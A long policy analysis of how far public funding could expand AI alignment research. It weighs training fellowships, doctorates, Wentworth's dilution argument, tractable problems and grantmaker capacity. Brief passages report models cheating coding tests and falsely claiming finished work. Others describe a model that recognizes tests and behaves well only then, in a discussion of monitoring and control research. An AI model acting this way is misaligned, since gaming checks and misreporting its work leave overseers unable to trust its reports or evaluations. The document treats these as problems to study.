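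Companies compete for junior researchers too. More than 40% of participants in Anthropic's fellowship program later joined the company full time, according to Longterm Wiki, an unofficial compilation. Whether that is a loss depends on what they do there. A former organizer of recruiting workshops for the field wrote, in reply to Kidd, that his most obvious effect on any participant was that the person quit their job a few months later to make OpenAI's models more capable.

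### What training programs cost and achieve

According to Kidd, each additional MATS fellow would cost $40,800 in 2026. An online introductory reading course with places for 342 people cost much less, at £440 per student, but such a course is not expected to produce a researcher by itself. For two other research programs, Longterm Wiki gives only the stipend, not the cost of staff, offices and computing.

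| Program | Length | Cost per person | Reported results | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks | $40,800 for each extra fellow | About 80% of pre-2025 alumni work on AI safety | Kidd |
| Anthropic Fellows | 6 months | About $55,000, stipend only | Over 40% hired by Anthropic | Longterm Wiki |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | £11,000, stipend only | All five papers from summer 2024 appeared at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | Longterm Wiki |

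Training costs are rising. In summer 2026, a MATS fellow received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. Technical fellows who start in January 2027 will get $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for computing. That comes to as much as $62,000 over twelve weeks, not counting housing and meals.

The results are harder to assess than the costs. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 78% of the alumni who answered a survey were working on alignment, but only 46% had answered. If none of the rest worked on alignment, the true share was 36%, and if all of them did, it was 90%. A later MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 replies and came with a warning that successful alumni were more likely to respond. In its latest cohort, 94% of respondents are listed as working at an AI safety organization and 100% at a leading AI company, which can't both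 describe people's main jobs. The written summary puts connections and a stronger résumé ahead of skills as the main benefits, but the table has skills first, with 32 mentions against 30 for the résumé and 24 for connections.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* also finds a rate of about 80% across several programs, but its author warns against relying on the figure. The rate can't hold for all 2,000 of this year's graduates, because that would be 1,600 people, more than twice the number of technical staff in the whole field. Most likely, the best-known programs place most of their fellows and the rest place far fewer.

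Even a perfect survey of alumni wouldn't show what the training achieved, because it has nothing to say about what the same people would have done otherwise. MATS picks about 120 fellows from some 2,200 applicants, and many of those it picks would have done well anywhere. Kidd has said that the program aims more to speed up people who were already heading for the field than to convert outsiders. Suppose 80% of fellows end up in AI safety and 40% would have done so anyway. Each additional researcher then costs $40,800 divided by 0.4, or $102,000. If 70% would have done so anyway, the cost is $408,000. The published data are compatible with both. (The calculation gives no credit for making someone a better researcher or getting them started a year sooner, which may be most of the benefit.)

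People who know MATS well disagree about whether its fellows are getting better. Kidd points to rising mentor ratings and programming scores. A critic replied that the typical fellow had become worse in each recent cohort, and that half of them couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Someone who took part in both the fourth and eighth cohorts replied to Kidd's post that he thought quality had slipped a little, though the fourth had contained more very weak people. The two sides seem to want different things from fellows, since someone can be an excellent engineer and have no interest in the long-term risks.

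A public funder could test whether fellowships help keep people in the field by asking programs to choose at random among applicants near the cutoff and to follow those admitted and those rejected for five years. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other were still working in the field, a trial with about 80 people in each group would usually detect the difference. The large programs have enough applicants near the cutoff to fill both groups within a year or two, and the trial would cost little beyond the fellowships.

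### Doctorates, fellowships and faculty posts

More short fellowships would probably add the least. Philanthropists already fund many of them, some have unfilled places, and graduates outnumber the jobs. Training is also a small part of the cost of producing a senior researcher. If one fellow in five becomes senior, producing one senior researcher means training five fellows, which costs about $200,000 in total. Employing all five for four years at $150,000 a year each costs another $3 million, although they do research during that time.

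Public money could do more by paying for those four years. The organizations Teichman interviewed complained that three months is often too short to tell who can work independently and who does well only under close supervision. Posts of two years or more would give people time to show whether they can work independently. Kidd has been raising money for a one- or two-year residency for senior researchers. If a US program got its first money in October 2027, the earliest a new item in the next budget could be funded, it could have people at work in early 2028. The juniors among them would begin to supervise others around 2032.

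Doctorates take longer. Students who started in autumn 2028 would finish around 2033, and most would need about two more years before they could lead a group. They do useful research along the way, and a doctoral student costs less than an engineer at a nonprofit. But the number of places depends on the number of supervisors. The headcount includes about 130 technical people at universities, many of whom must be students. If 30 are professors who can each take one or two new students a year, they have room for 30 to 60. A government that wanted 200 new students a year would need professors from machine learning, cryptography or statistics to supervise most of them.

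Faculty posts create that room, provided they go to people who weren't already supervising alignment research. A university that advertised in late 2027 could have a new professor by autumn 2028 or 2029, with students from the first year. Suppose a government adds 20 posts a year, each costing $500,000 a year including two or three students and some computing, and 10% of the professors leave annually. The annual cost starts at $10 million and reaches about $65 million by the tenth year. In the growth model, that is roughly the spending needed to increase the number of senior researchers from 299 to 526.

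Whether these timetables are acceptable depends on when the research is needed. Coefficient Giving is planning for the possibility that AI transforms the world within the next few years. In that case, doctorates funded now would produce their first senior researchers too late, and nearly all the benefit would have to come from grants to established scientists. If there are 15 years, better training would eventually contribute more than recruitment. A government that doesn't know how much time there is could start by funding established scientists, who can supervise almost at once, and add doctoral places as it learns how many of those scientists are good at alignment research.

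## Whether there are enough tractable problems, and the dilution argument

A government that found enough supervisors would also need tractable problems for the new researchers, meaning problems that a competent newcomer can start on and whose results other people can check. If only a dozen people know where to begin, more money won't speed up the work much, and if nobody can check the results, the funder may pay for a hundred answers without learning which are right.

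### Sorting problems by whether people can check the results

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Experts can verify the result of a crisp task, such as a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment, and usually agree about it. A fuzzy task, such as interpreting a paper's results, has no clear standard of success, so reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down a rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

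Empirical work with a measurable outcome is the easiest kind of alignment research to hand to a newcomer. For example, developers give models coding tasks that the models can't complete honestly and count how often they cheat. According to the developers' own figures, cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. A good programmer could retrain a smaller model, run the same tasks before and after, and see whether the rate falls. Another group could then repeat the experiment.

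Theoretical work produces proofs. A theorist might try to prove that the honest side in a debate between two models can win without much more computation than the dishonest side. Someone new to alignment who knows the relevant mathematics can start on this, and a referee can check the proof line by line. But the referee can't check the same way whether its assumptions hold for real models. A commenter in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, the 2023 discussion that Wentworth started, made this point when someone compared alignment with pure mathematics.

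Conceptual work does not end in a measurement or a proof. Researchers ask, for example, what it would mean for a language model to have a goal, and whether a model that behaves well under supervision would still do so once it could escape supervision. A newcomer can write an essay on these questions in a week, but other researchers have no agreed way to settle whether it is right, whether or not they find it persuasive.

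Many projects combine several of these. A team that uses one AI model to look for bad behavior in another has to choose which behaviors to look for, build situations that might bring them out, and decide how to read ambiguous transcripts before it can count the instances it found. Someone then has to decide what the count implies about the next model, and that conclusion is much harder for other people to check than the count.

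A funder can increase the number of tractable problems by having experts write them down. AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the agenda for the UK's Alignment Project, starts from two broad aims: to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and to design systems that don't try. It divides these into questions for different disciplines, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, and encourages readers to go straight to their own subject. A mathematician who has never read about alignment can start with a question in familiar terms.

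The agenda covers some subjects in much more detail than others. AISI attributes most of this to where its staff and collaborators have worked so far, and warns readers not to treat the level of detail as a ranking. So the list of problems partly reflects how much time a few people have had to write it. Paying a senior researcher to spend two months turning a vague subject into twenty well-defined questions would cost little compared with the salaries of the people who could then work on them.

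### What researchers think more money could achieve

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank behind the study, invited 515 people, mainly people who had written relevant papers, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Of the 43 who described their background, about half were academics and only one worked mainly in government.

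Respondents rated the areas they knew from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. An area was important if solving it would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing over 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, and tractable if another $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. All but one respondent gave at least one area a 4 or higher on both scales.

The table shows some of the areas closest to alignment, with the number of raters in brackets. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person does hard tasks with help from many copies of a model, developers train a new model to imitate the result, and the process repeats.

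| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) |
| Control of untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) |
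| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) |

These numbers are fragile. If one of the four people who rated work on deception had scored its tractability two points lower, the average would have fallen from 4.25 to 3.75. Respondents also chose which areas to rate, and most people think their own subject is important and could use $10 million, so it isn't surprising that nearly all of them found a good opportunity. Defining tractability in terms of measurable progress favored research that consists of measuring things.

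Even so, the areas with high tractability scores mostly involve testing or monitoring current models. Raters were less confident that $10 million would help with eliciting latent knowledge or iterated distillation, which both aim to help people supervise models whose work they can't judge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that important areas with low scores need larger, multi-year programs. But a low score could also mean that nobody knows how to start, in which case a larger program wouldn't help, and the survey doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

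O'Brien and colleagues' list of the 15 most promising areas allows a rough estimate of how much money the tractable ones could use. Thirteen score at least 4 on both scales. The other two fall short on tractability, although the list was supposed to exclude such cases. Three of the 13 are about people misusing AI to carry out cyberattacks or make weapons. Giving each of the remaining ten $10 million over two years would cost $50 million a year. At $300,000 per researcher, including computing and overheads, this would employ about 170 people, or more than a quarter of the technical workforce in 2025.

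Nobody asked the respondents what a second $10 million would do, or whether two areas would need the same people. Their answers therefore support an increase of tens of millions of dollars a year but provide little evidence about an increase of hundreds of millions. The answers are also nearly two years old, and models have become much more capable since.

### The argument that a large program would dilute the field

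In the 2023 discussion, somebody asked Wentworth what would happen if alignment research received $100 billion a year. He replied that people would flood in with projects that had "alignment" in the title but were useless for solving the problem, and that such projects would soon make up over 90% of the field.

Wentworth thought the harm would go beyond the wasted money. Ordinary researchers vastly outnumber the best ones, so they decide which ideas become popular. Once most of them did useless work, they would judge papers and grant applications by standards unrelated to usefulness. In other sciences, experiments eventually expose such mistakes, but he believed alignment has no reliable test of progress. Politicians wouldn't notice either, because they would rely on whoever the field regarded as experts. He said he would rather have no funding than public funding.

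The question was about $100 billion, which at $300,000 each would employ about 330,000 researchers, over 500 times the technical workforce in 2025. One participant replied that Wentworth's objections were about the size of the budget and the difficulty of the subject, so they would apply whoever provided the money, and that the field was still smaller than linguistics. That is a good reply to anyone who uses Wentworth's argument against a $50 million program. But even a small field can grow too fast, so it matters when the mechanism Wentworth describes would begin to do harm.

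Adding useless projects can't by itself reduce the amount of good research. Suppose half of 600 researchers do useful work and a government pays for 5,400 more. If only 10% of the newcomers do useful work, the number of researchers doing useful work still rises from 300 to 840.

Now suppose that readers can't recognize good work and build on whatever they come across. The chance that they pick up a given piece of good work is then the share of good work in the field, which falls from 50% to 14%. The amount of good work that gets used is the number of useful researchers multiplied by this share. It falls from 150 to 118, although the field has grown tenfold.

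| Share of newcomers who do useful work | Good work used, if readers can recognize it | Good work used, if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| No expansion | 300 | 150 |
| 5% | 570 | 54 |
| 10% | 840 | 118 |
| 20% | 1,380 | 317 |

If readers can't recognize good work, the expansion helps only when more than about 12% of newcomers do useful work. If readers can recognize it, the expansion always helps, but it may still be a poor use of money. If 10% of newcomers do useful work, for example, the government pays ten people for each one who contributes. Real readers are somewhere between these extremes, so Wentworth's argument may hold only for subjects where good work is hard to recognize.

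He made a similar argument with a folk tale, after a critic asked him to name any good research that public funding would have prevented. A farmer catches a leprechaun, who shows him the tree where his gold is buried and promises not to remove the ribbon the farmer ties around it. When the farmer comes back with a shovel, every tree in the forest has a ribbon. Under public funding, the good research would still exist, but nobody could find it.

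### How many of the added projects would be useful

The best available clue is the rough estimate that only $2 million to $3 million of the $150 million requested from Lightspeed Grants, or at most 2%, was for good projects. The top of the estimate's range implies 17%. Because the range includes the break-even figure of 12%, we can't tell from it whether a real program would be above or below that figure.

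A funder also doesn't accept everyone who applies. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 50 have good projects. Reviewers who accept 80% of the good projects and 5% of the bad ones would fund 40 good and about 48 bad, so 46% of the funded projects would be good. Reviewers who accept half of the good projects and 20% of the bad ones would fund 25 good and 190 bad, so only about 12% would be good. Depending on the reviewers, the same applicants can produce a healthy program or one at the break-even point. Wentworth's figure of over 90% useless is plausible for a government that has to spend $100 billion and can't turn many people away, but much less plausible for one that can leave money unspent.

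### Who sets a field's standards

Wentworth returned to this part of his argument in *The Median Researcher Problem*. His main example is a field where most researchers understand statistics poorly. The best researchers can see that a popular finding rests on a faulty analysis, but the typical researcher can't and keeps citing it. He thinks this happened in psychology, where many well-known findings failed to replicate.

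Several readers disagreed with him about the cause. One recalled a researcher who knew, before those failures became famous, that his work rested on weak foundations but felt that his field required him to work that way. Another quoted a warning from the late 1950s that researchers tended not to publish results that weren't statistically significant. If plenty of people knew about the problem and did nothing, incentives were at least as much to blame as ignorance. A funder can change those incentives by paying people to repeat experiments.

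Others doubted that the typical researcher has so much influence. The head of a laboratory decides how everyone in it works, and one commenter thought that perhaps a fifth of researchers have most of the influence in any field. Neither side offered measurements, but if the commenter is right, a government could expand alignment research without lowering its standards if it chose the group leaders carefully.

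The most useful objection is that the effect of dilution depends on what the field produces. An average engineer can see that the best engineers' machines work better and copy them without understanding why. Physicists' theories end up in navigation satellites, which would give wrong positions if the theories were badly mistaken. In psychology and nutrition, by contrast, clear results are hard to get and the public badly wants them, so people who claim to have answers do well. One commenter considered planetary science sound, even though its evidence arrives slowly, because nobody is impatient for a particular conclusion. Alignment is closer to nutrition in this respect, since companies want to hear that their models are safe enough to sell.

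One reader defended parapsychology. In the 1960s, an experimenter tested whether people who said they could leave their bodies could read a hidden number. One subject apparently succeeded, but the result didn't hold up when others tried to repeat it. The reader argued that a field in which experiments can fail this badly will eventually correct itself, and that fields in which nothing could fail to replicate deserve more suspicion. Much conceptual alignment research produces nothing that could fail to replicate.

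### The comparison with cancer research

Wentworth also compared alignment with cancer research, on which the US government has spent heavily since it declared a "war on cancer" in the 1970s. Cancer drugs fail in clinical trials more often than other drugs. He thought it plausible that if cancer funding were cut to a tenth, the success rate of cancer drugs in trials would rise to that of other drugs, and patients would benefit about as much as before.

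*Estimation of Clinical Trial Success Rates and Related Parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2019) analyzed trials of about 21,000 compounds between 2000 and 2015. It estimated that a cancer drug entering its first human trials had a 3.4% chance of approval, compared with 20.9% for drugs in all other areas.

But it doesn't follow that five out of six cancer trials were a waste. The expected value of a trial is its chance of success multiplied by the value of a success. If a new cancer drug is worth six times as much as the average new drug, a sensible funder will support cancer trials with a sixth of the usual chance of success. Drug companies also pay for most of these trials, so the success rate partly reflects what they hope to earn. Cutting five-sixths of the trials would preserve the benefits only if somebody could tell in advance which drugs would fail.

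Wong, Siah and Lo estimate that the success rate for cancer drugs also rose from 1.7% in 2012 to 8.3% in 2015, without a tenfold cut in funding. They also found that trials that used biological markers to select patients succeeded more often. So the success rate depends on scientific knowledge as well as on the amount of money.

Wentworth noted that the trial figures don't show that most cancer research is useless, because research projects and trials don't match up one to one. The person who had asked about the $100 billion pointed out that cancer research would produce far less if 300 perfectly coordinated people did all of it. According to the American Cancer Society, the US death rate from cancer was about a third lower in 2022 than in 1991. Much of that drop came from people smoking less, but better treatment contributed too. Wentworth accepted that cancer research had made steady progress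 and credited clinical trials, which show whether a drug works even when most of the research behind it is poor. We therefore can't learn much about alignment from the comparison until we know whether alignment has anything similar to clinical trials.

### Whether alignment has a test of progress

Bowkis and colleagues largely agree with Wentworth that it doesn't. Researchers want to know whether a very capable model would act against people if it had the chance to do serious harm, but they can't safely give it that chance. Instead they test substitutes, such as a weaker model or one with a deliberately planted fault, and then have to judge how far the result applies to the model they care about.

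A developer who wrongly concludes that a very powerful model is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake. Other sciences recover from bad judgments by trying again. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light traveled through a medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory led them to abandon the idea, and nobody was harmed in the meantime.

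For present models, Wentworth's claim is too strong. Developers can count how often a model cheats on a coding task, and auditing exercises show which tools find a planted fault. People also learn from the behavior of released models, whose failures have so far been survivable. Alignment researchers therefore have a ground-truth signal (evidence, independent of their opinions, that a method works), but this evidence is weaker for models much more capable than the ones they tested.

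Adding more tests of the same kind may not help much. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if there is a 10% chance that the model can recognize when researchers are testing it and behaves well in every test, the chance that all five miss it is about 10%, even if each test still misses 20% of the time overall. That is about 300 times higher, and a sixth test would barely reduce it. Bowkis and colleagues call this problem aggregating correlated evidence, and they expect it to get worse when AI systems with the same training do much of the research.

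The return on additional funding can fall quickly even if every project is competent. A sixth test that shares a weakness with the first five adds almost nothing, but research into whether models can recognize when they are being tested could be very valuable.

### Whether private funders would do better

Wentworth thought private funders had at least understood the problem well enough to take it seriously before it was popular, which helped them pick out useful work. A critic asked why they should be any better at this than public funders. The critic believed, from his own observations and conversations with funders, that private grantmakers mostly relied on superficial signs and rarely looked closely at technical details. He also pointed out that universities support plenty of specialized research that no politician understands.

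His other example was French mathematics. The French state funds unusually many secure academic jobs for its population, and he counted 13 Fields Medals for France against 15 for the United States, which has about five times as many people. This is good evidence that public money can support excellent theoretical research. But mathematicians can check each other's proofs, so it is weak evidence of how the same system would handle conceptual work on alignment.

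Relying on experts is harder in alignment because they don't all agree on what they are trying to achieve. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) cites a study by Roytburg and Miller, who found that researchers concerned with preventing AI takeover and those concerned with AI's social judgment mostly cite their own side. A ministry could therefore get quite different advice depending on which group it consulted first, though the citations don't show that the two aims conflict.

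Wentworth's preference for no public money also depended heavily on his worry that the money would speed up AI capabilities. Leaving that aside, he was unsure whether a large, undirected program would do good or harm, but was confident it would achieve less than a tenth of what simple multiplication would suggest. AI companies already spend so much on capabilities that a public alignment fund of a few hundred million dollars probably wouldn't speed up that work much, especially if it turned down projects that would mainly improve a product. The case against public funding itself is therefore considerably weaker than the case against growing it too fast.

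### Where dilution is a real danger in 2026

One participant suggested that dilution would matter less for experimental work, which gets decent feedback. He mentioned machine learning, which he believed was largely publicly funded. He said the field still makes good progress despite its huge size, helped by leading conferences that accept only about a quarter of submissions. This seems right for measurable alignment experiments. If a method for reducing cheating doesn't work, another group can find that out in a few weeks, even if the method is popular among mediocre researchers.

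Wentworth agreed that such work can provide a useful foundation, but he thought the most dangerous problems were the ones without good feedback, since people need little research to deal with a danger they can see coming. A field that rewards measurable progress would drift away from those problems. The survey ratings give this some support, since respondents thought money would go further in testing present models than in learning to supervise stronger ones. But his argument is about how to divide the budget, and a funder can address it by reserving some of the money for harder problems. Experimental work could probably absorb most of a larger budget without much dilution, as long as part of the money pays people to repeat important results and to look for weaknesses that many tests share.

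In theoretical work, a large influx of newcomers would mostly produce theorems that are correct but irrelevant to alignment. Referees from mathematics would catch errors but not irrelevance, so each proposal needs a reader who knows how models behave. The number of well-posed questions also limits how many theorists can start, which is another reason to pay alignment researchers to write such questions.

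For conceptual work, Wentworth's argument mostly holds. Newcomers can produce plausible essays faster than anyone can evaluate them, and no experiment will later separate the good ones from the bad. A government that advertised hundreds of jobs in this area would probably make the good work harder to find. But conceptual work needs little money. Fifty people at $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year, and a funder could choose them slowly and support them for a long time. The funder would need to choose well, because these people would help decide which experiments are informative and therefore how to spend the rest of the budget.

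## Whether funders can find, judge and oversee enough projects

A funder needs grantmakers to find, judge and oversee projects, and it can run out of their time before it runs out of money. If it has ten grantmakers and each can handle 20 grants a year, it will make about 200 grants whether its budget is $50 million or $500 million. With the larger budget, it has to make bigger grants, look at each one less closely or leave money unspent. Good researchers with a good problem may get nothing because nobody at the funder had time to read their proposal.

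### Where a grantmaker's time goes

To judge an application, a grantmaker reads the proposal, asks specialists about it, talks to the applicants and often gets them to change the plan. In a popular funding round, much of this work goes into projects that the grantmaker rejects.

Renewing a grant takes less time per dollar than making a new one, because the grantmaker already knows the group and can look at what it did with the last grant. Renewals can also be very large. Coefficient Giving recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. That is more than twice what it gave Epoch over the previous four years. But Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity, so its past work is weaker evidence of how well the larger organization will perform.

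Creating an organization that nobody has proposed takes the most time. The grantmaker has to decide what the field lacks, find someone who could run it, persuade them to leave their job and help them through the first months. Coefficient Giving's staff would like to see dozens of new projects, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies and more independent auditors, but they haven't had good applications for many of them. They have therefore moved staff time to this work and closed an open call for proposals to make room for it.

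It would be harder for a ministry than for a foundation to privately pick a founder and give her $10 million, because officials would have to explain why nobody else could compete for the money.

### Coefficient Giving's expansion

Coefficient Giving's growth is the closest thing to a test of how much money the field can absorb. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

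It got there partly by changing its procedures. Grantmakers now spend less time investigating each grant, and a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Managers also cut steps that caused delays, especially for grants clearly above the bar for funding. The grants also got bigger. Most of the grants over $20 million that its global catastrophic risks teams have ever made date from 2026. Two nonprofits, Resolution and Redwood Research, account for about $230 million, nearly a quarter of the expected total for the year.

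A funder can commit about six times as much money to the field as it did two years earlier. It is too early to tell whether the money buys good research, because researchers haven't done most of the work yet. Coefficient Giving calls the dollar figures a proxy and says it puts impact first when impact conflicts with moving money.

Spending also lags behind commitments, because Redwood's grant covers two years and Epoch's covers three. If groups spend each commitment evenly over three calendar years, starting with the year they receive it, spending in 2026 comes to (168 + 351 + 1,000)/3, or about $506 million. That is nearly three times the $180 million a year it would cost to employ the 600 technical people in the 2025 headcount at $300,000 each. Some of the difference goes to security and fieldbuilding, and some to the higher salaries and larger computing budgets that Coefficient Giving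 now encourages. The rest has to pay for people new to the field, and it's too early to know how good they are.

The funding bar may have moved too. The person who leads this grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner, which makes research done today more valuable. Coefficient Giving also wants groups to grow before other philanthropists bring new money, so some of its grants pay for capacity that later donors are meant to use. We therefore can't tell from the rising totals how much money the field could have absorbed at the 2024 bar. A better test would be to have outside experts judge the value of each paper in a random sample from 2024 and 2026 grants, with names and dates hidden.

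### Whether staff time is really the limit

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. When it advertised for AI grantmakers in May 2026, it expected each new hire to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At those rates, 10 to 33 people could handle $1 billion in a year. But it often hires fewer people than planned, and that month it extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

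Grantmaking doesn't always require long experience. One team leader said that four of the team's grantmakers had joined straight from university or around the time of graduate school, and all four directed a lot of money in grants in their first 18 months. (A reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.) But a team can only take on so many beginners before it needs more experienced managers, so grantmaking has much the same supervision problem as research.

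A skeptic replied that he could immediately name five organizations that could make good use of another $10 million, including METR, MATS and Apollo Research. He has worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another philanthropic funder, which hires people who know the field, has them spend a month or two looking into applicants, and gives away millions of dollars on their advice. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the smaller fund is doing harm and should stop if it doesn't.

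The team leader answered that Coefficient Giving already supported many of the same groups, and that others were below its bar or waiting in its queue. He said it also sometimes knew something discouraging about an applicant that a temporary reviewer might miss. He expected the new hires to spend most of their time on strategy and creating organizations, which takes much longer than responding to applications.

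Both may be right, because they are talking about different work. A few well-informed people can increase the budgets of known groups within a couple of months, and a shortage of permanent staff is a poor reason not to let them. But they can't find a founder and build a new organization that way. Coefficient Giving's record also suggests that its procedures were part of the problem. Three months after it warned that millions would go unspent for lack of grantmakers, it committed $352 million in one month, and it says its new procedures let each grantmaker do much more.

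Faster approval leaves fewer people to catch a mistake. Another commenter brought up Coefficient Giving's earlier grant to OpenAI, which looked terrible in hindsight, and thought the organization should publicly examine what went wrong. A government would face more of this criticism than a foundation, so it could adopt temporary reviewers more easily than two-person approvals.

### The UK's Alignment Project

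The best public example is the UK's Alignment Project, which drew over 800 applications from researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the quality of the team. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then considered the full proposals. Sixty projects, about 7.5% of the applications, received funding from a total of £27 million.

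The 2025 headcount of the field listed only 115 organizations, so at least 350 of the 466 institutions weren't on it. One award went to a team that includes the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who will apply the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. An open government call can therefore find established scientists whom alignment funders might never have approached.

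In February 2026, UK AISI promised that applications for the next round would open in the summer. It has since posted a notice on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. The notice gives no reason.

Several members of the team that ran the fund, including Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, also left during 2026 to start Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research. Resolution's announcement doesn't connect their departure with the missing second round, and the two may be unrelated. Irving (2025) wrote that he and the alignment team had gone through the 800 applications themselves. A public funder that uses its own researchers as reviewers loses a reviewer whenever one of them takes another job.

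### How the Genesis Mission chose among 5,000 applications

The US Genesis Mission, which funds AI for science rather than alignment, had a much larger funding round. The challenges listed in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) range from pediatric cancer to tracing nuclear material. The round still shows how many applications an experienced agency can process.

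The $5 billion covers awards, data and facilities from more than 15 agencies, and the selected projects will receive much less than that. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the money comes from existing agencies such as NASA and the National Science Foundation, while federal research funding as a whole is due to fall in 2027.

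The 278 projects that the Energy Department announced in July share roughly $293 million, the available research funding reported in MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. That figure is consistent with the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), which reports that the largest award, $60 million for nuclear energy, is about a fifth of the total. The other 277 projects would then get about $840,000 each on average.

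Scientists had sent in over 5,000 applications (Dahlkamp, 2026, *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*), so fewer than 6% succeeded. The Department of Energy chose the winners within eight months of Genesis's launch in November 2025. In October 2026, it added 12 larger awards totaling $159 million (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*).

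The Energy Department could move this quickly because it has funded physics, chemistry and materials science for decades and knows who can review proposals in those fields. It has no comparable list of alignment reviewers. If it advertised an alignment program through its normal channels, it could also miss many of the field's researchers. More than half of the technical people in the alignment headcount worked at nonprofits and startups, but nonprofits lead only four of the 278 projects in the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Universities lead 168 and national laboratories lead 87.

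### What rejected applications show

Energy Secretary Chris Wright took the number of high-quality proposals as a sign that Genesis could grow further. Someone who runs a program has an obvious reason to think so, and outsiders can't check the quality of the proposals without reviewers' scores. The UK figures allow a better estimate, although it depends heavily on which rejected proposals are counted.

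The UK fund made 60 awards totalling £27 million, an average of £450,000 each. It left £333 million of good research unfunded if all of the roughly 740 rejected applications deserved that much, or about £18 million if only the 41 that reached the shortlist did.

Irving's figures suggest an even smaller sum. In November 2025, he wrote that about 100 applications were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. By February, it had found another £12 million. If he had not already counted that money, the fund was still short by £1 million to £5 million, the price of 2 to 11 more projects of average size. In that case, the reviewers would have rejected at least 30 of the 41 on their merits. Irving was appealing for donations at the time, so he had little reason to understate the shortfall.

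The lowest estimate is also the most credible, because it comes from someone who had seen the applications. But it only covers proposals submitted in one round, by researchers who had heard of a new fund and had a few weeks to apply. Reviewers who read 800 applications will also have missed some good ones. A second round might have attracted better proposals, including improved versions of rejected ones. UK AISI could make the estimate much firmer by publishing how many of the 41 it would have funded with more money.

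### Why review costs favor large grants

A small grant takes nearly as much checking as a medium-sized one. The AI Security Institute caps its Challenge Fund grants at £200,000, but still expects recipients to attend a kick-off meeting, report on financial and other measures of progress, and meet staff regularly. If the Alignment Project had divided its £27 million into grants of that size on the same terms, staff would have had to oversee 135 projects and review up to 1,620 monthly reports a year.

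We can use the Alignment Project's selection figures to estimate how much staff time such a fund needs, though the hours here are invented. Say that staff spend 3 hours on every application, another 40 on each shortlisted one, and 30 on overseeing each funded project for a year. The total is then

800 × 3 + 101 × 40 + 60 × 30 = 8,240 hours,

or 137 hours per funded project. If each person works 1,600 hours a year, the fund needs about five people. The table keeps the budget at £27 million and the work at 137 hours per project, and changes only the size of the grants. Each member of staff costs £100,000 a year.

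| Average grant | Number of grants | Staff needed | Staff cost as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50,000 | 540 | 46 | 17% |
| £450,000 | 60 | 5 | 2% |
| £2.7 million | 10 | 1 | 0.3% |

Large grants deserve more scrutiny, so the last row is too optimistic. But even if each of the ten large grants took five times as long, the fund would still need slightly fewer staff than for 60 medium-sized ones.

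When staff are scarce, a funder may be right to prefer a large grant that does less good per dollar. Suppose a funder wants at least $1 of value for each dollar it spends. A $200,000 grant that returns $3 per dollar produces $400,000 more than this minimum, while a $5 million grant that returns $1.20 per dollar produces $1 million more. If a grantmaker has time for just one of them, the funder should choose the large one.

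With another grantmaker, the funder could make both grants. At 137 hours each, the new grantmaker could handle nearly 12 small grants like the smaller one in a year. Together they would produce about $4.7 million more than the bar requires, while her salary might be $200,000. So a government that makes only very large grants should first check whether it has hired enough reviewers.

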